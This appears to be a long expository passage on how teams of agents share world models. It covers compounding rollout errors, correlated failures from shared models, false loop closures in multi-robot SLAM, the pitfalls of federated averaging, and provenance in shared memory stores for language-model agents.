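Long-term consistency is difficult because each prediction in a rollout becomes the input for the next. Suppose a world model has probability p of making a significant error at each step, regardless of what happened before. The probability that a rollout of k steps contains at least one error is

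1 − (1 − p)^k

At 2 per cent error per step, this gives 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26 per cent, for a 15-step rollout.

| Error per step | 5 steps | 8 steps | 15 steps | 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 8% | 14% | 45% |
| 2% | 10% | 15% | 26% | 70% |
| 5% | 23% | 34% | 54% | 95% |

In practice, errors are not independent. If a model wrongly predicts that a door is open, it may then predict that the agent walks through it, and predict what is in the next room. An early error can also lead to a situation unlike the training data, where the model is less reliable. But some errors don't affect the agent's choices.

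Wang and colleagues derived an upper limit on the prediction error in CALL. It combines errors in what a vehicle knows about the present, errors in its model of what happens next, and errors due to limited training. Leaving out some details, the limit after k steps is proportional to

N + N² + … + N^k

where N measures how strongly the network and the policy amplify a small difference from one step to the next. If N is 0.9, this sum never exceeds 9. If N is 1.1, it grows from about 7 after five steps to about 35 after 15. This is a worst case, and the measured accuracy of CALL declined much more slowly. The formula also shows why its two kinds of message do different jobs. Latent states improve a vehicle's beliefs about the present, while waypoints improve its predictions of how the traffic will change.

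Larger teams make rollouts harder to predict. In an eight-a-side battle, each agent has seven teammates. If the model mispredicts each of them 2 per cent of the time, it will get at least one teammate wrong in about 13 per cent of steps and in about two-thirds of eight-step rollouts. Deihim and colleagues warn that errors from interactions between agents can spread through a whole rollout. They use rollouts of 16 steps for teams of up to three, 12 for teams of four to six, and eight for larger teams.

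Short rollouts that start from real moments limit the damage from model errors, but they also leave out consequences that take longer to appear, as MA-JEPA's trouble with kiting may illustrate. In another approach, Kaplowitz and colleagues train MA-JEPA to predict five steps in a row from its own output, and compare its predictions with real observations after two, four and five steps. Training then penalises gradual drift as well as errors in single steps.

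An agent in the real environment gets a new observation at every step, so a wrong prediction about the present may be corrected quickly, but its effect on the agent's policy can last much longer. For example, an agent that has practised driving through an imaginary gap in a wall may try to drive through the real wall at the same place.

### Why a shared model makes agents fail together

Suppose ten warehouse robots have to brake on a wet floor, and any model trained for this job has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly predicting that they will stop in time. If the robots share one model, there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten will skid and a 90 per cent chance that none will. If each has its own model and the models err independently, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one robot will skid, but only a one in ten billion chance that all ten will.

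The expected number of skidding robots is one in both cases. Sharing a model doesn't make an average robot more likely to skid, and may make skidding less likely if the shared model learns from more data. But it makes robots fail together. A warehouse can usually cope with one broken robot because the others can take over its work, and sharing a model weakens that protection.

Separate models can also reveal errors when their predictions differ. If nine models predict a skid and one predicts a safe stop, an engineer has a reason to test the floor before any robot drives on it. Ten copies of one model always make the same prediction from the same input, so comparing them can't reveal an error. But once someone finds an error in the shared model, a single correction fixes it for all ten robots.

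Real models fall between these extremes. Two models with the same design, trained on similar data, will make many of the same mistakes, as Kohli's language models did despite coming from different developers. Deihim et al. and Kaplowitz et al. report how often their teams won, but not how often several agents made the same mistake at once, so we can't tell from their results how much more often agents fail together when they share a model.

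Training inside a shared model can make the problem worse, because every policy may learn to exploit the same errors, much as Ha and Schmidhuber's controller exploited errors in its own model.

Agents with identical weights can still hold different beliefs, so an error about the current situation usually stays with the agent that made it. Messages like those in CALL make the agents' beliefs, and therefore their errors, less separate.

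### Joining several robots' maps

Robots can also share knowledge of a place by building a common map. According to *3D Foundation Model-Based Loop Closing for Decentralized Collaborative SLAM* (2026), each robot in collaborative SLAM usually maps its surroundings alone and then shares information so the maps can be combined.

Each robot records its path as a series of poses, each consisting of a position and a direction. It measures how far it has moved between poses, for example by counting wheel turns or comparing camera images. Small errors add up, so a robot that has driven 98 metres may record 100. If robots start in different places, it may also be unclear at first how their maps fit together.

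The robots connect their maps by finding places that both have visited. When the system recognises such a place, it calculates one robot's pose there relative to the other's. Researchers call this match an inter-robot loop closure. A correct match shows how the two maps fit together, and further matches reduce the errors each robot accumulated on its own.

Robots can find where their maps overlap without sending each other complete maps. In *DRACo-SLAM2* (2025), a system for underwater robots, each robot groups its sonar readings into objects and sends the others a compact map of them. If part of a map it receives resembles part of its own, the robot requests detailed readings for only the overlapping objects and uses them to align the two maps precisely.

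In the last step, joint optimisation, a program adjusts the poses of all the robots to fit the movement measurements and the matches as closely as possible. The simplest method minimises the sum of the squared differences between the measurements and the adjusted map. *Multi-Robot Decentralized Collaborative SLAM in Planetary Analogue Environments* (2026) explains that most systems reduce computing time by incorporating landmarks into the measurements between poses, so that the program adjusts only the poses. In Swarm-SLAM, the system it describes, neighbouring robots elect one robot to do this calculation for the group.

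### How one false match bends the whole map

Different places can look alike, especially in tunnels, corridors and car parks. If the system mistakes two of them for the same place, the optimisation will adjust the map to fit this false match.

Suppose robots A and B leave the same charging dock and drive down a straight hotel corridor. Each measures its movement every 10 metres, with no error. A stops at a fire door 110 metres from the dock, and B stops at an identical door at 80 metres. The system wrongly concludes that they are at the same door.

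The two doors are 30 metres apart on the map, but the match requires a distance of zero. The program can reduce this conflict by shortening A's 11 movements and lengthening B's eight. If it gives the match the same weight as each movement, it gets the smallest sum of squares by spreading the 30 metres equally over all 20 measurements, at 1.5 metres each. Each of A's 10-metre movements shrinks to 8.5 metres, and each of B's stretches to 11.5. The map now puts A's door at 93.5 metres and B's at 92.

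| | True distance from dock | Distance on the bent map |
|---|---|---|
| A after 50 metres | 50 m | 42.5 m |
| B after 50 metres | 50 m | 57.5 m |
| A's fire door | 110 m | 93.5 m |
| B's fire door | 80 m | 92 m |

One false match has distorted both paths along their entire length, even though both robots measured their movement correctly. Both passed the same spot at 50 metres, but their estimates of its position now differ by 15 metres. If both had seen a charging point there, the map might show two. Any robot that downloads the map will inherit these errors, even if it has never been in the corridor.

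The program bends the map because it minimizes the sum of squared differences. Leaving the false match completely unsatisfied would add 30², or 900, to that sum, while bending the map adds 20 × 1.5², or 45.

### Checking matches against each other

Correct matches should agree with each other. Suppose the system also recognises places that both robots did pass, at 20, 50 and 70 metres from the dock. A and B each travelled 30 metres between the places at 20 and 50 metres, so these two matches are consistent. But A travelled 60 metres between the place at 50 metres and the supposedly shared fire door, while B travelled only 30, so at least one of those two matches must be false.

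Pairwise consistency maximisation (PCM) repeats this comparison for every pair of matches, then keeps the largest set of matches that are all consistent with one another. In the corridor, the three correct matches form this set. The fire-door match is consistent with none of them, so PCM rejects it before the optimisation begins, and the map stays straight. DOOR-SLAM, an earlier system for teams of robots, uses this method. *DRACo-SLAM2* uses a related check on groups of matches, because repeating patterns on the seabed or underwater structures can otherwise produce misaligned maps.

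Swarm-SLAM uses graduated non-convexity (GNC) to deal with false matches during the optimisation. GNC replaces the squared difference with a penalty that stops growing once the difference is large. If the false match in the corridor could add at most 1 to the total penalty, bending the map to fit it would add far more, so the program would leave the map straight. However, the program can more easily get stuck on a poor solution with this kind of penalty. GNC therefore begins with a penalty close to the ordinary square and gradually makes it more tolerant of large differences.

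Both methods need enough correct evidence. If the robots had only one correct match and one false one, PCM could detect the conflict but could not determine which match to reject. The checks must also allow for ordinary measurement errors. If the robots' estimates of their movements could be off by five metres, a false match between doors four metres apart may pass.

*Who Went Where When on the Lunar Surface* (2026), a paper on teams of lunar rovers, describes both methods as very effective against errors caused by places that look alike, but insufficient when a robot actively supplies misleading information. Chance false matches usually contradict one another, but a robot that fabricates data can make its false matches agree.

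Robots that share accurate data can run into the same problem in a building with identical floors. Suppose A maps the third floor of the hotel and B maps the fourth, which has the same layout, doors and carpets. The system may match every door on one floor with the door directly above it. These matches are all false, but they are consistent with each other because the doors are the same distances apart on both floors. PCM would keep them all, and the shared map would merge the two floors into one. More matches of the same kind wouldn't expose the mistake, but a height sensor on each robot could.

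## What happens when models learned in different places are merged?

Federated learning lets agents merge what they have learned when they can't pool their raw experience, for example because it contains patient records or business secrets. The merged model can fill gaps in each agent's knowledge, but it can also be wrong for an agent whose environment differs from the others'.

### How federated averaging works

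Most merging methods build on federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2017. Pereira and Amini (2025), in *Heterogeneous Federated Reinforcement Learning Using Wasserstein Barycenters*, found little variation in how reinforcement-learning systems apply it:

1. A server sends every agent a copy of the same model.
2. Each agent trains its copy on its own experience for a while.
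3. Each agent uploads its new weights and keeps its experience to itself.
4. The server calculates the average of the uploaded weights, usually a weighted one.
5. The server sends the result to all the agents, and the cycle repeats.

In the standard version, agents with more data count for more. Yang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Agent Optimization*, write the update as

new weights = old weights + Σ (nₖ/n) × Δₖ

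where Δₖ is the change that agent k made to its copy, nₖ is the number of records it trained on, n is the total for all agents, and Σ means adding up the results for every agent. Suppose one agent has 300 records and raises a weight by 0.04, while another has 100 records and lowers the same weight by 0.04. The merged weight rises by 0.75 × 0.04 − 0.25 × 0.04, or 0.02.

### Two correct models with a wrong average

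Suppose two warehouse robots learn how far they slide after braking. Each has a simple world model with one weight, w, and predicts its sliding distance by multiplying w by its speed. Robot A works on dry concrete and learns that w is 0.2. Robot B works on smooth tiles and learns that w is 0.6. At two metres per second, A predicts a slide of 0.4 metres and B predicts 1.2 metres, and each is right for its own floor.

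If the robots have equal amounts of data, the merged weight is 0.4, and both predict 0.8 metres. A brakes too early and stops 0.4 metres short of its shelf, while B brakes too late and hits its own. If A has three times as much data as B, the merged weight is 0.3 and the prediction is 0.6 metres. A's error shrinks to 0.2 metres, but B's grows to 0.6. Weighting by data therefore favours whichever environment supplied the most records.

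More rounds don't solve the problem, because each robot relearns its own value during local training and the next average changes it again. Each robot could keep the version it has after local training, or the robots could add the type of floor to the model's inputs so that a single model could learn both distances.

According to *Personalized Observation Normalization for Federated Reinforcement Learning in Simulation Environments with Heterogeneity* (2026), the usual goal for agents with the same states, actions and rewards but different transition functions is one policy that performs well in every environment. Such a policy sometimes exists. Pereira and Amini trained controllers to balance poles of different lengths on moving carts, and report that the merged controller worked for all of them. This is plausible because a controller should move the cart under a falling pole whatever the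 pole's length. However, no single value of w is right for both braking robots, so no method of averaging can find one.

Averaging two good actions can also produce a bad one. If one robot has learned to pass a pillar on the left and another on the right, a robot that steers at the average of their angles will hit the pillar. He and Joshi (2026) warn in *FedGuide* that averaging can favour actions that lie between those the agents use. Their server keeps several models of behaviour and gives each agent its own mixture of them, so "left" and "right" can both remain options.

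*Beyond Easy Clients* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, cites earlier work showing that an averaged policy generally falls further short of the best possible one as the training environments become more different. *Federated Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Critic Regularization* (2026) notes that most merging methods focus on average reward, which can hide rare outcomes that matter for safety. For example, a robot that usually arrives early but occasionally crashes can have the same average reward as one that is always slightly late.

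Yang and colleagues propose a stricter test than average performance. They define an agent's collaboration gain as its performance on its own tasks after merging minus the performance it would have reached alone. They require this gain to be zero or higher for every agent, because an agent that loses from merging has no reason to take part. In the braking example, the gain is negative for both robots.

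### A benchmark on hospital records

*Understanding Trajectory Heterogeneity in Federated World Model Learning* (Wei, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests federated averaging and nine related methods on world models of intensive-care patients. The state is a set of physiological measurements, the actions are treatments, and each model predicts the measurements up to 32 hours ahead. The records come from MIMIC-IV, a large clinical database, and cover eight disease groups, each with its own model.

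Wei and colleagues divided patient records among 30 or 50 simulated participants according to how ill each patient was at the time. When a patient's condition changed enough, the next records went to a different participant. Because participants did not share records, one could have the records of a crisis without the records of what led to it.

In one split of the data among 30 participants, a model trained by federated averaging had 15 to 25 per cent more error than a model trained in one place, depending on the disease group. Both models were trained on roughly the same number of examples, counting repeats. The central model was trained five times on a tenth of the data, while the federated model was trained on about 40 per cent of the data, mostly once. A lack of varied data therefore seems unlikely to explain the federated model's higher error.

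Dividing the same records among 50 participants instead of 30 raised the error in 15 of 16 comparisons. The average increase was 1.2 or 3.3 per cent, depending on which of two medical scores measured how ill a patient was. The finer division also broke up more of the patients' histories. In the most fragmented case, only 22 per cent of the available 32-hour sequences stayed with one participant, and training used only 7.6 per cent because a tenth of participants took part in each round. The complete sequences also over-represented the most severely ill group, which supplied 64 per cent of them but only 31 per cent of all starting points.

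The finer division raised the error most for predictions one hour ahead, which need no long sequence, so missing long sequences cannot be the whole explanation. Wei and colleagues point out that the finer division also shortened the history available before each prediction and changed the mix of patients each participant saw.

Most of the nine alternatives did not help. FedProx, which discourages each participant's model from moving far from the shared one during local training, reduced the average error by 0.56 per cent but made no difference to predictions 32 hours ahead. Two methods performed almost exactly like federated averaging, and six had 13 to 27 per cent more error. Some of these six may have done worse because of their settings. For SCAFFOLD and FedMuon, the server's changes to the model were less than 1 per cent as large as those in federated averaging, so the model may have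 learned little in the five rounds of training.

The benchmark shows that merging can be a poor substitute for training on pooled records, but it uses only one data source and one random seed. No participant trained alone, so the results can't show whether any of them would have done better that way.

### Five language-model agents with different tasks

*Fed-SE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) did include agents that trained alone. It gave five copies of Llama 2, a language model with seven billion weights, different tasks: following instructions in a simulated grid world, shopping on a website, crafting items, finding a way through a maze, and playing the word game Wordle. Each agent trained only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the unchanged original model. In the federated versions, a server averaged the five adapters in each of 20 rounds.

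The table shows how often the agents succeeded.

| Task | Trained alone | Trained on pooled data | Federated averaging | Fed-SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 64% | 62% | 70% | 92% |
| Shopping | 68% | 59% | 61% | 66% |
| Crafting | 34% | 36% | 49% | 52% |
| Maze | 20% | 36% | 28% | 80% |
| Wordle | 8% | 0% | 16% | 16% |

Federated averaging improved four agents but lowered the shopping agent's success rate from 68 to 61 per cent, a case of negative transfer. The simple average of the five rates still rose from 39 to 45 per cent. Chen and colleagues report an overall average that rose from 53 to 56 per cent, so they must have weighted the tasks unequally. Merging looks successful by either average, although the shopping agent would have done better without it.

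Training on pooled data hurt the shopping agent even more, and the Wordle agent never succeeded. Merging weights trained on separate data therefore worked better than pooling the data for four of the five tasks, the opposite of what Wei and colleagues found. The results may differ because their participants were all learning how the same kind of patient changes over time, whereas a shopping site and a maze have little in common. But the two experiments also differ in many other ways.

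In Fed-SE, the agents also practise between rounds of averaging and train on their successful attempts. This raised the simple average to 61 per cent, but the shopping agent still did slightly worse than it had alone. The other agents in the table trained only on fixed examples, so much of Fed-SE's advantage may come from the extra practice. To isolate the effect of merging, Chen and colleagues would have needed to test agents that practised without sharing.

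When agents also trained on failed attempts, the overall average fell from 66.1 to 40.5 per cent, and success at Wordle dropped to zero after the eighth round. Chen and colleagues conclude that imitating failures quickly contaminated the merged model. One agent's errors could plausibly reach the others this way, but every agent also trained on its own failures, so the result doesn't show how much of the damage spread between them.

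Chen and colleagues also tried giving more weight to agents with more successful attempts. The overall average fell to 59.8 per cent. They attribute the drop to easy tasks, which produced more successes and so dominated the merged model.

Averaging adapters can introduce errors even when agents agree. Each adapter's effect comes from multiplying two small tables of numbers, and Fed-SE averages the tables separately. If each table held a single number, one agent could store an effect of 6 as 1 × 6 and another could store it as 6 × 1. Averaging each table gives 3.5, and 3.5 × 3.5 is 12.25, about twice the effect each agent had learned. Starting each round from the same adapter helps limit such differences between agents. Chen and colleagues leave better ways of merging adapters to future work.

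### Sharing rules together with their scope

FedWorld, the system by Hou from which the example of the ten shops comes, merges written rules instead of weights. Halfway between a refund and store credit there is no useful third rule, so the system has to decide which agents each rule is valid for. It works in four stages:

1. Each agent turns its experience into abstract rules. A rule lists the state beforehand, the action, any conditions, the effect and any exceptions. For example, if an order has shipped and the customer cancels, the effect is a refund. Customer names and full records stay with the agent.
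2. The server aligns rules from different agents that describe the same kind of event. Agents may use different words for the same action, or the same word for different actions, so the server also compares the states, conditions and effects.
3. The server estimates each rule's scope from the agents that support or contradict it. It labels the rule as shared by everyone, specific to a cluster of similar agents, private to one agent, or unresolved.
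4. An agent uses its own rule if it has one. If not, it looks for a rule whose scope includes it. If it finds none and has no other local prediction to fall back on, it abstains from making a prediction.

In the experiments, a rule counted as shared only if at least three agents and at least 60 per cent of eligible agents supported it, and no more than 10 per cent contradicted it. An agent is eligible if the situation can arise in its environment, so an agent whose shop never ships anything is not counted for a rule about shipped orders. The server keeps unresolved rules in case more evidence arrives, but agents cannot use them.

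### The cost of filtering

A filter can block useful rules as well as harmful ones. Hou describes the trade-off with a formula:

net transfer = (1 − β) × p₊ − α × p₋

Here p₊ is the share of cases where the agent is wrong on its own and another agent's rule would correct it, and β is the share of useful rules that the filter withholds. The term p₋ is the share of cases where the agent is right but an unsuitable rule could overwrite its answer, and α is the share of those unsuitable rules that the filter lets through.

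Suppose p₊ is 20 per cent and p₋ is 5 per cent.

| Method | Useful rules withheld | Harmful rules admitted | Net transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool everything | 0% | 100% | 20 − 5 = 15 points |
| Moderate filter | 10% | 20% | 18 − 1 = 17 points |
| Strict filter | 40% | 0% | 12 − 0 = 12 points |
| Share nothing | 100% | 0% | 0 points |

The moderate filter is best overall. The strict filter never breaks a correct answer, but it blocks so many useful rules that it yields less net transfer than pooling everything. A system that shared nothing would also avoid all negative transfer, so a low rate of harm isn't enough to show that a filter works.

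The formula follows almost directly from its definitions and counts every error equally, though a wrong answer about a refund may do far less harm than a wrong answer about a medicine. It also doesn't show whether the 5 per cent of cases at risk are spread across all the agents or belong mostly to two of them.

### What Hou's experiments found

Hou tested FedWorld on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for shops and airlines, and on the ALFWorld household simulation. The τ-bench test used 11 agents with different business policies, and the ALFWorld test used 12 agents in different households. The table gives the share of predictions about the effects of actions that were correct, followed by the share of tasks that agents completed.

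| Test | Own experience only | Everything pooled | FedWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench: gaps in own rules | 0.712 | 0.794 | 0.836 |
| τ-bench: majority is right for this agent | 0.731 | 0.913 | 0.924 |
| τ-bench: majority is wrong for this agent | 0.694 | 0.556 | 0.722 |
| τ-bench: tasks completed | 0.512 | 0.548 | 0.624 |
| ALFWorld: gaps in own rules | 0.574 | 0.724 | 0.786 |
| ALFWorld: majority is right for this agent | 0.704 | 0.906 | 0.922 |
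| ALFWorld: majority is wrong for this agent | 0.653 | 0.431 | 0.681 |
| ALFWorld: tasks completed | 0.447 | 0.486 | 0.593 |

Pooling everything helped agents with gaps in their knowledge and agents whose environment matched the majority's. Where the majority was wrong for an agent, pooling lowered accuracy by 13.8 percentage points in τ-bench and 22.2 points in ALFWorld. FedWorld avoided this loss and, in both tests, was 2.8 points more accurate than agents relying only on their own experience. Hou attributes this small gain to narrow-scope rules that filled gaps in the agents' own rules.

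Even so, pooling everything raised the average task completion rate by 3.6 points in τ-bench and 3.9 points in ALFWorld. Someone who checked only that average would conclude that unfiltered sharing worked. But the average can rise even when sharing harms some agents. For example, using the τ-bench accuracies, if the majority is right for eight agents out of ten and wrong for the other two, pooling raises average accuracy from 0.72 to 0.84 but makes those two agents much less accurate. A system could detect this harm by tracking each agent's collaboration gain.

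Hou also tested which part of the system prevented the harm. When the majority was wrong in τ-bench, aligning the rules without checking their scope gave an accuracy of 0.611, still worse than using no outside rules. Searching every agent's detailed records gave 0.583. The extra detail did not help because a record can describe a very similar situation in a shop with a different policy.

Filtering appeared to reduce accuracy only slightly when the majority was right. FedWorld was 0.8 points less accurate than alignment alone in τ-bench and 0.6 points less accurate in ALFWorld. FedWorld agents also made fewer unnecessary moves, averaging 1.46 per τ-bench task compared with 2.37 for agents that relied on their own experience.

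These results come from a preprint by one author, Hou, who constructed the agents and their conflicting environments. Hou also assumes that the same action in the same abstract situation always has the same effect. FedWorld doesn't yet handle chance, hidden parts of the state or actions that take a long time. For example, a courier who is late 30 per cent of the time would both support and contradict the rule "the parcel arrives on time". The benefit of filtering also depends on how often environments conflict, and the experiments can't show how common that is among real businesses.

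### The ten shops under both methods

In the example of the ten shops, agents 1 to 8 serve shops that give refunds, and agents 9 and 10 serve shops that give credit. Agent 3 has never handled a cancellation after shipment. Agent 4 wrongly believes that cancelling wipes out loyalty points, and only two other agents have evidence against this.

Suppose ten agents use federated averaging, each storing its estimated chance of a refund as a single number, and all have the same total amount of data. The seven experienced agents in refund shops store 1, agents 9 and 10 store 0, and agent 3 starts with an uninformed 0.5. Their average is 0.75. In later rounds, agent 3 keeps the merged number because it has no evidence to change it, while the others return to their own values before the next average. The merged number therefore settles at 7/9, or about 0.78. Agent 3 now correctly expects a refund,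 but whenever agents 9 and 10 use the merged model, they wrongly expect one too.

Averaging deals better with the loyalty points. Agent 4 stores a 1 for the chance that the points disappear, the two agents with contrary evidence store 0, and the other seven start at 0.5. The average is 0.45 after the first round and settles at one third, so none of the agents using the merged model expects the points to disappear. But if those two agents had never served a customer with points, only agent 4 would be changing the average, because the other nine would return the merged number unchanged. The average would start at 0.55 and rise towards 1, and the whole group would come to share agent 4's mistake without any other agent seeing evidence for it.

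FedWorld treats the refund rule differently. Seven of the ten agents support it, which is enough for a shared rule, but two contradict it, and that 20 per cent is above the limit. Among the agents at the eight refund shops, seven support the rule and none contradicts it, so the server can label it as specific to that cluster. Agent 3 receives the rule if the server has placed agent 3 in the right cluster, without having seen it handle a cancellation. Agents 9 and 10 keep their own rule.

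Only one agent supports the rule about loyalty points, so the rule stays private and can't mislead the other nine. FedWorld's preference for local rules protects agents 9 and 10 from the majority, but it can also keep agent 4 from learning from the majority and correcting its mistake. Hou's description lets an agent consult others when its own rule is unreliable, but the published algorithm always returns the local rule if there is one. Followed literally, the algorithm would leave agent 4 with its false belief even though two other agents have the evidence to correct it.

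A single exceptional shop is also harder to protect than two. Suppose agent 9's shop also gave refunds and only agent 10's gave credit. Eight agents would support the refund rule and one would contradict it. That is exactly 10 per cent, so the server would label the rule as shared by everyone. Agent 10 would be safe only because it already had its own rule.

If agent 10 were new and had never handled a cancellation, no agent would contradict the refund rule. The server would label the rule as shared, and agent 10, having no rule of its own, would adopt it and promise its first customer a refund that the shop doesn't give. Reading the shop's cancellation policy could prevent this error, but counting other agents' experience can't.

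## How do language-model agents share written knowledge of their environment?

Language-model agents mostly pool what they learn as text in a shared store, where a mistaken entry becomes available to other agents as quickly as a correct one. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) wrote eight facts to their own memory service, and other agents could find each one within two seconds.

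### One claim's path through a shared store

Suppose the ten customer-service agents use one store. A customer asks agent 6 to change the delivery address of an order that the shop has already packed. The order system accepts the change because the courier hasn't collected the parcel yet. The claim then takes this path:

1. Agent 6 observes the order system's reply.
2. Its language model summarises the case as "Delivery addresses can be changed after packing".
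3. Agent 6 writes this sentence to the store, perhaps with its name and the date.
4. The store indexes the entry so that other agents can search for it.
5. The next day, agent 2 gets a similar request, and its search returns the entry.
6. The software running agent 2 adds the entry to the model's context, the text the model reads before it responds.
7. Agent 2 promises the customer the change. But the courier has already collected this parcel, which goes to the old address.
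8. Before anyone complains, agent 2 writes a new entry: "Address change agreed for a packed order, as the rules allow."

Agent 6 observed the case correctly, but its summary left out the condition that made the address change possible. Agent 2 couldn't tell from the summary that anything was missing. Its own entry now looks like a second case supporting the rule, although it is based on agent 6's entry and agent 2 never saw an address change succeed.

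Honest errors can enter at several other points along the path.

| Error | Where it enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misobservation | Observing | Agent 6 mistakes the billing address for the delivery address |
| Invention | Summarising or writing | The entry mentions a fee that nobody charged |
| Lossy summary | Summarising | "The system accepted the request" becomes "The parcel arrived at the new address" |
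| Loss of conditions | Summarising | "Before the courier collects it" disappears |
| Wrong attribution | Writing | The entry presents a customer's claim as something the order system showed |
| Staleness | After writing | The shop stops allowing changes, but the entry stays the same |

Keeping the original record makes some of these errors easier to find. *Forgetful but Faithful*, a 2025 design for agents that must protect private information, stores each summary as a new record linked to its sources, rather than replacing them. Agent 2 could have followed such a link to the order system's reply and checked whether the courier had collected the parcel. The link wouldn't have helped if agent 6 had misread the reply and stored only its own account.

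### Why similarity doesn't test truth

To make entries searchable, a store usually converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with an agent's question and returns the entries whose embeddings are most similar. A common measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · k) / (|q| × |k|)

Here q and k are the two lists of numbers, q · k is the sum of the products of the numbers in the same position, and |q| and |k| are the lists' lengths as vectors. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It measures how closely two texts are related, so a false statement about address changes can score as high as a true one when compared with a question about them.

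In *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025), a system for several users and agents, a language model turns each finished conversation into fragments, each with a key and a value. The search compares the agent's question only with the keys. A fragment with the key "address change after packing" would therefore get the same score whether its value was "allowed" or "not allowed".

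Similarity also doesn't show whether a claim applies to the agent's case. *MAP-Graph* (2026), a design for shared memory, points out that a score based only on an entry's content can't show where the entry came from or whether somebody has withdrawn one of its sources. The store may therefore return an entry that is on the right topic but shouldn't support the agent's decision. In the service that Margalit and colleagues tested, searches restricted to one group of agents returned entries from other groups in 72 of 164 attempts. A separate test found no such entries in 80 searches, so the first rate may not be typical.

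A filter that removes near-duplicates may reject a correction as a copy of the entry it corrects. For example, "The service runs in Frankfurt" and "The service runs in Dublin" are nearly identical as text. Margalit and colleagues tried to add 400 entries in contradictory pairs, and their duplicate filter rejected 206 of them. They attribute some rejections to a lack of variety in their test sentences, so the rate could be lower in ordinary use.

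### Seen and told look the same to the model

A language model reads its context as one sequence of text, so the agent's observations, its teammates' messages and the entries it retrieves from the store all arrive in the same form. In the household experiments in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026), the software inserted a partner's messages among the agent's own past actions.

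Developers can add a label, such as "reported by agent 6 on 3 March", and train or instruct the model to treat reports with more caution. But the label is also text, and nothing built into the model makes it give a report less weight than an observation. The label can also disappear when an agent writes a summary. If "Agent 6 reported that the address could be changed" becomes "The address could be changed", the next reader may think the agent that wrote the summary saw this itself.

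Software outside the model can keep the distinction more reliably. *SciMARS* (2026), a system for scientific research by teams of agents, stores observations, interpretations, findings and hypotheses in a shared graph. An observation can include a reference to the file or program run it came from. The software also checks that links between records follow the rules, which can prevent a record from citing one that doesn't exist. Checking whether an interpretation follows from the observation it cites is harder.

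### What the main designs record about source and time

*Memory Sharing for Large Language Model based Agents* (Gao and Zhang, 2024) describes an early design in which all agents contribute to one pool. According to the survey *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), the pool contains pairs of prompts and answers, and a retriever selects the relevant ones for each new task. Another survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), finds that current frameworks either share everything, which exposes private information, or isolate each agent's memory, which prevents agents from learning from each other.

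*Collaborative Memory* lies between these extremes, with a private tier for each user and a shared one. Each fragment has a permanent record of when it was created, which user and agents contributed, and which resources, such as databases, they consulted. An agent can read a fragment on a user's behalf only if both of these conditions hold:

- the user is currently allowed to use every agent that contributed to it;
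- the reading agent is currently allowed to use every resource behind it.

If an agent loses access to the payroll database, it also loses access to every fragment based on it. These access rules protect confidential information but don't filter out false fragments. In their experiments, Rezazadeh and colleagues also let a language model redact or paraphrase fragments before storing them, which is another way a condition can be lost. They acknowledge that the models sometimes invent things.

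In one test, sharing stored answers cut agents' calls to databases and other resources by up to 61 per cent. This saves time and money, but an agent that skips a call also misses a chance to notice that a stored answer is out of date. The answers in that test couldn't become outdated because they came from a fixed collection of news articles.

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *G-Memory* that earlier team memories ignored how the agents had worked together. Their system stores insights, queries and interactions between agents in three tiers. Insights are the easiest to reuse because they are general, but they are also the furthest from any particular observation. Because the system also keeps the interactions, an agent can compare an insight with them. Margalit and colleagues say that neither *G-Memory* nor *Collaborative Memory* makes replacing outdated facts a basic operation.

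Sharing written knowledge is a basic operation in MemClaw, a service built by Margalit and colleagues. Each entry records its content, who wrote it, when it was written, where it came from and who may read it. An entry can also express a fact in three parts, such as "billing service", "region" and "Frankfurt". If a later entry gives the same service a different region, MemClaw marks the older entry as outdated and links the new one to it.

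| Design | Record of source | Record of time | Treatment of older claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Collaborative Memory* | User, agents and resources | Time of creation | No replacement as a basic operation |
| MemClaw | Writer, source system and earlier entries | Time of creation and links to replaced entries | Marks the older of two conflicting entries as outdated |
| *MAP-Graph* | Owner, source and parent entries | No separate field in its basic entry format | Can take account of withdrawn sources |

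To test MemClaw's record of sources, Margalit and colleagues wrote 50 chains of four entries. Each chain followed a technical fault from an observation through a hypothesis and a repair to a final check. The service traced all 50 chains from the last entry to the first and identified the correct writer at every step. The test program supplied the links between entries, so the result shows that the store preserves links but does not show that working agents would report everything they relied on.

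Replacing older claims is also risky, because the newer claim isn't always right. MemClaw's method only works for facts that can have one value at a time, such as where a service runs. Suppose agents record that an address can be changed after packing, and later that it can't. The first claim came from a parcel still in the shop, the second from one the courier had collected. Both are correct for their own case, but they look like a contradiction if neither says where the parcel was, and the memory store might discard the first.

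A store's admission policy is the rule that determines which claims agents should share. Even a complete record of each claim's source and time leaves this question open. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates it from access control, which determines only who may read and write.

### Exchanging only what a teammate doesn't know

Agents can also share knowledge without a common store. In CoBel-World, a system presented in *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), each agent keeps its own beliefs, estimates what its teammates believe, and sends a message only when a difference between those beliefs matters.

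CoBel-World stores beliefs in a simple formal language. If Alice sees Bob holding a banana, her record is

Alice BELIEVE (Bob HOLD banana)

If Bob tells her that he found an apple in the bedroom, she records

Alice BELIEVE (Bob BELIEVE (apple IN bedroom))

The second record keeps the apple's location as Bob's belief, so Alice can use it without confusing it with something she saw.

In CoBel-World, the agents agree before starting a task on the kinds of belief they will need to track. During the task, a language model updates each agent's beliefs after new observations and messages, then predicts what the teammate is likely to do. If Bob predicts that Alice will search the room he is already searching, he tells her his plan. If he expects no conflict, he keeps working. Bayesian updating would calculate a new probability for every possible state of the house after each observation. CoBel-World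 asks the language model to imitate this reasoning without calculating the probabilities.

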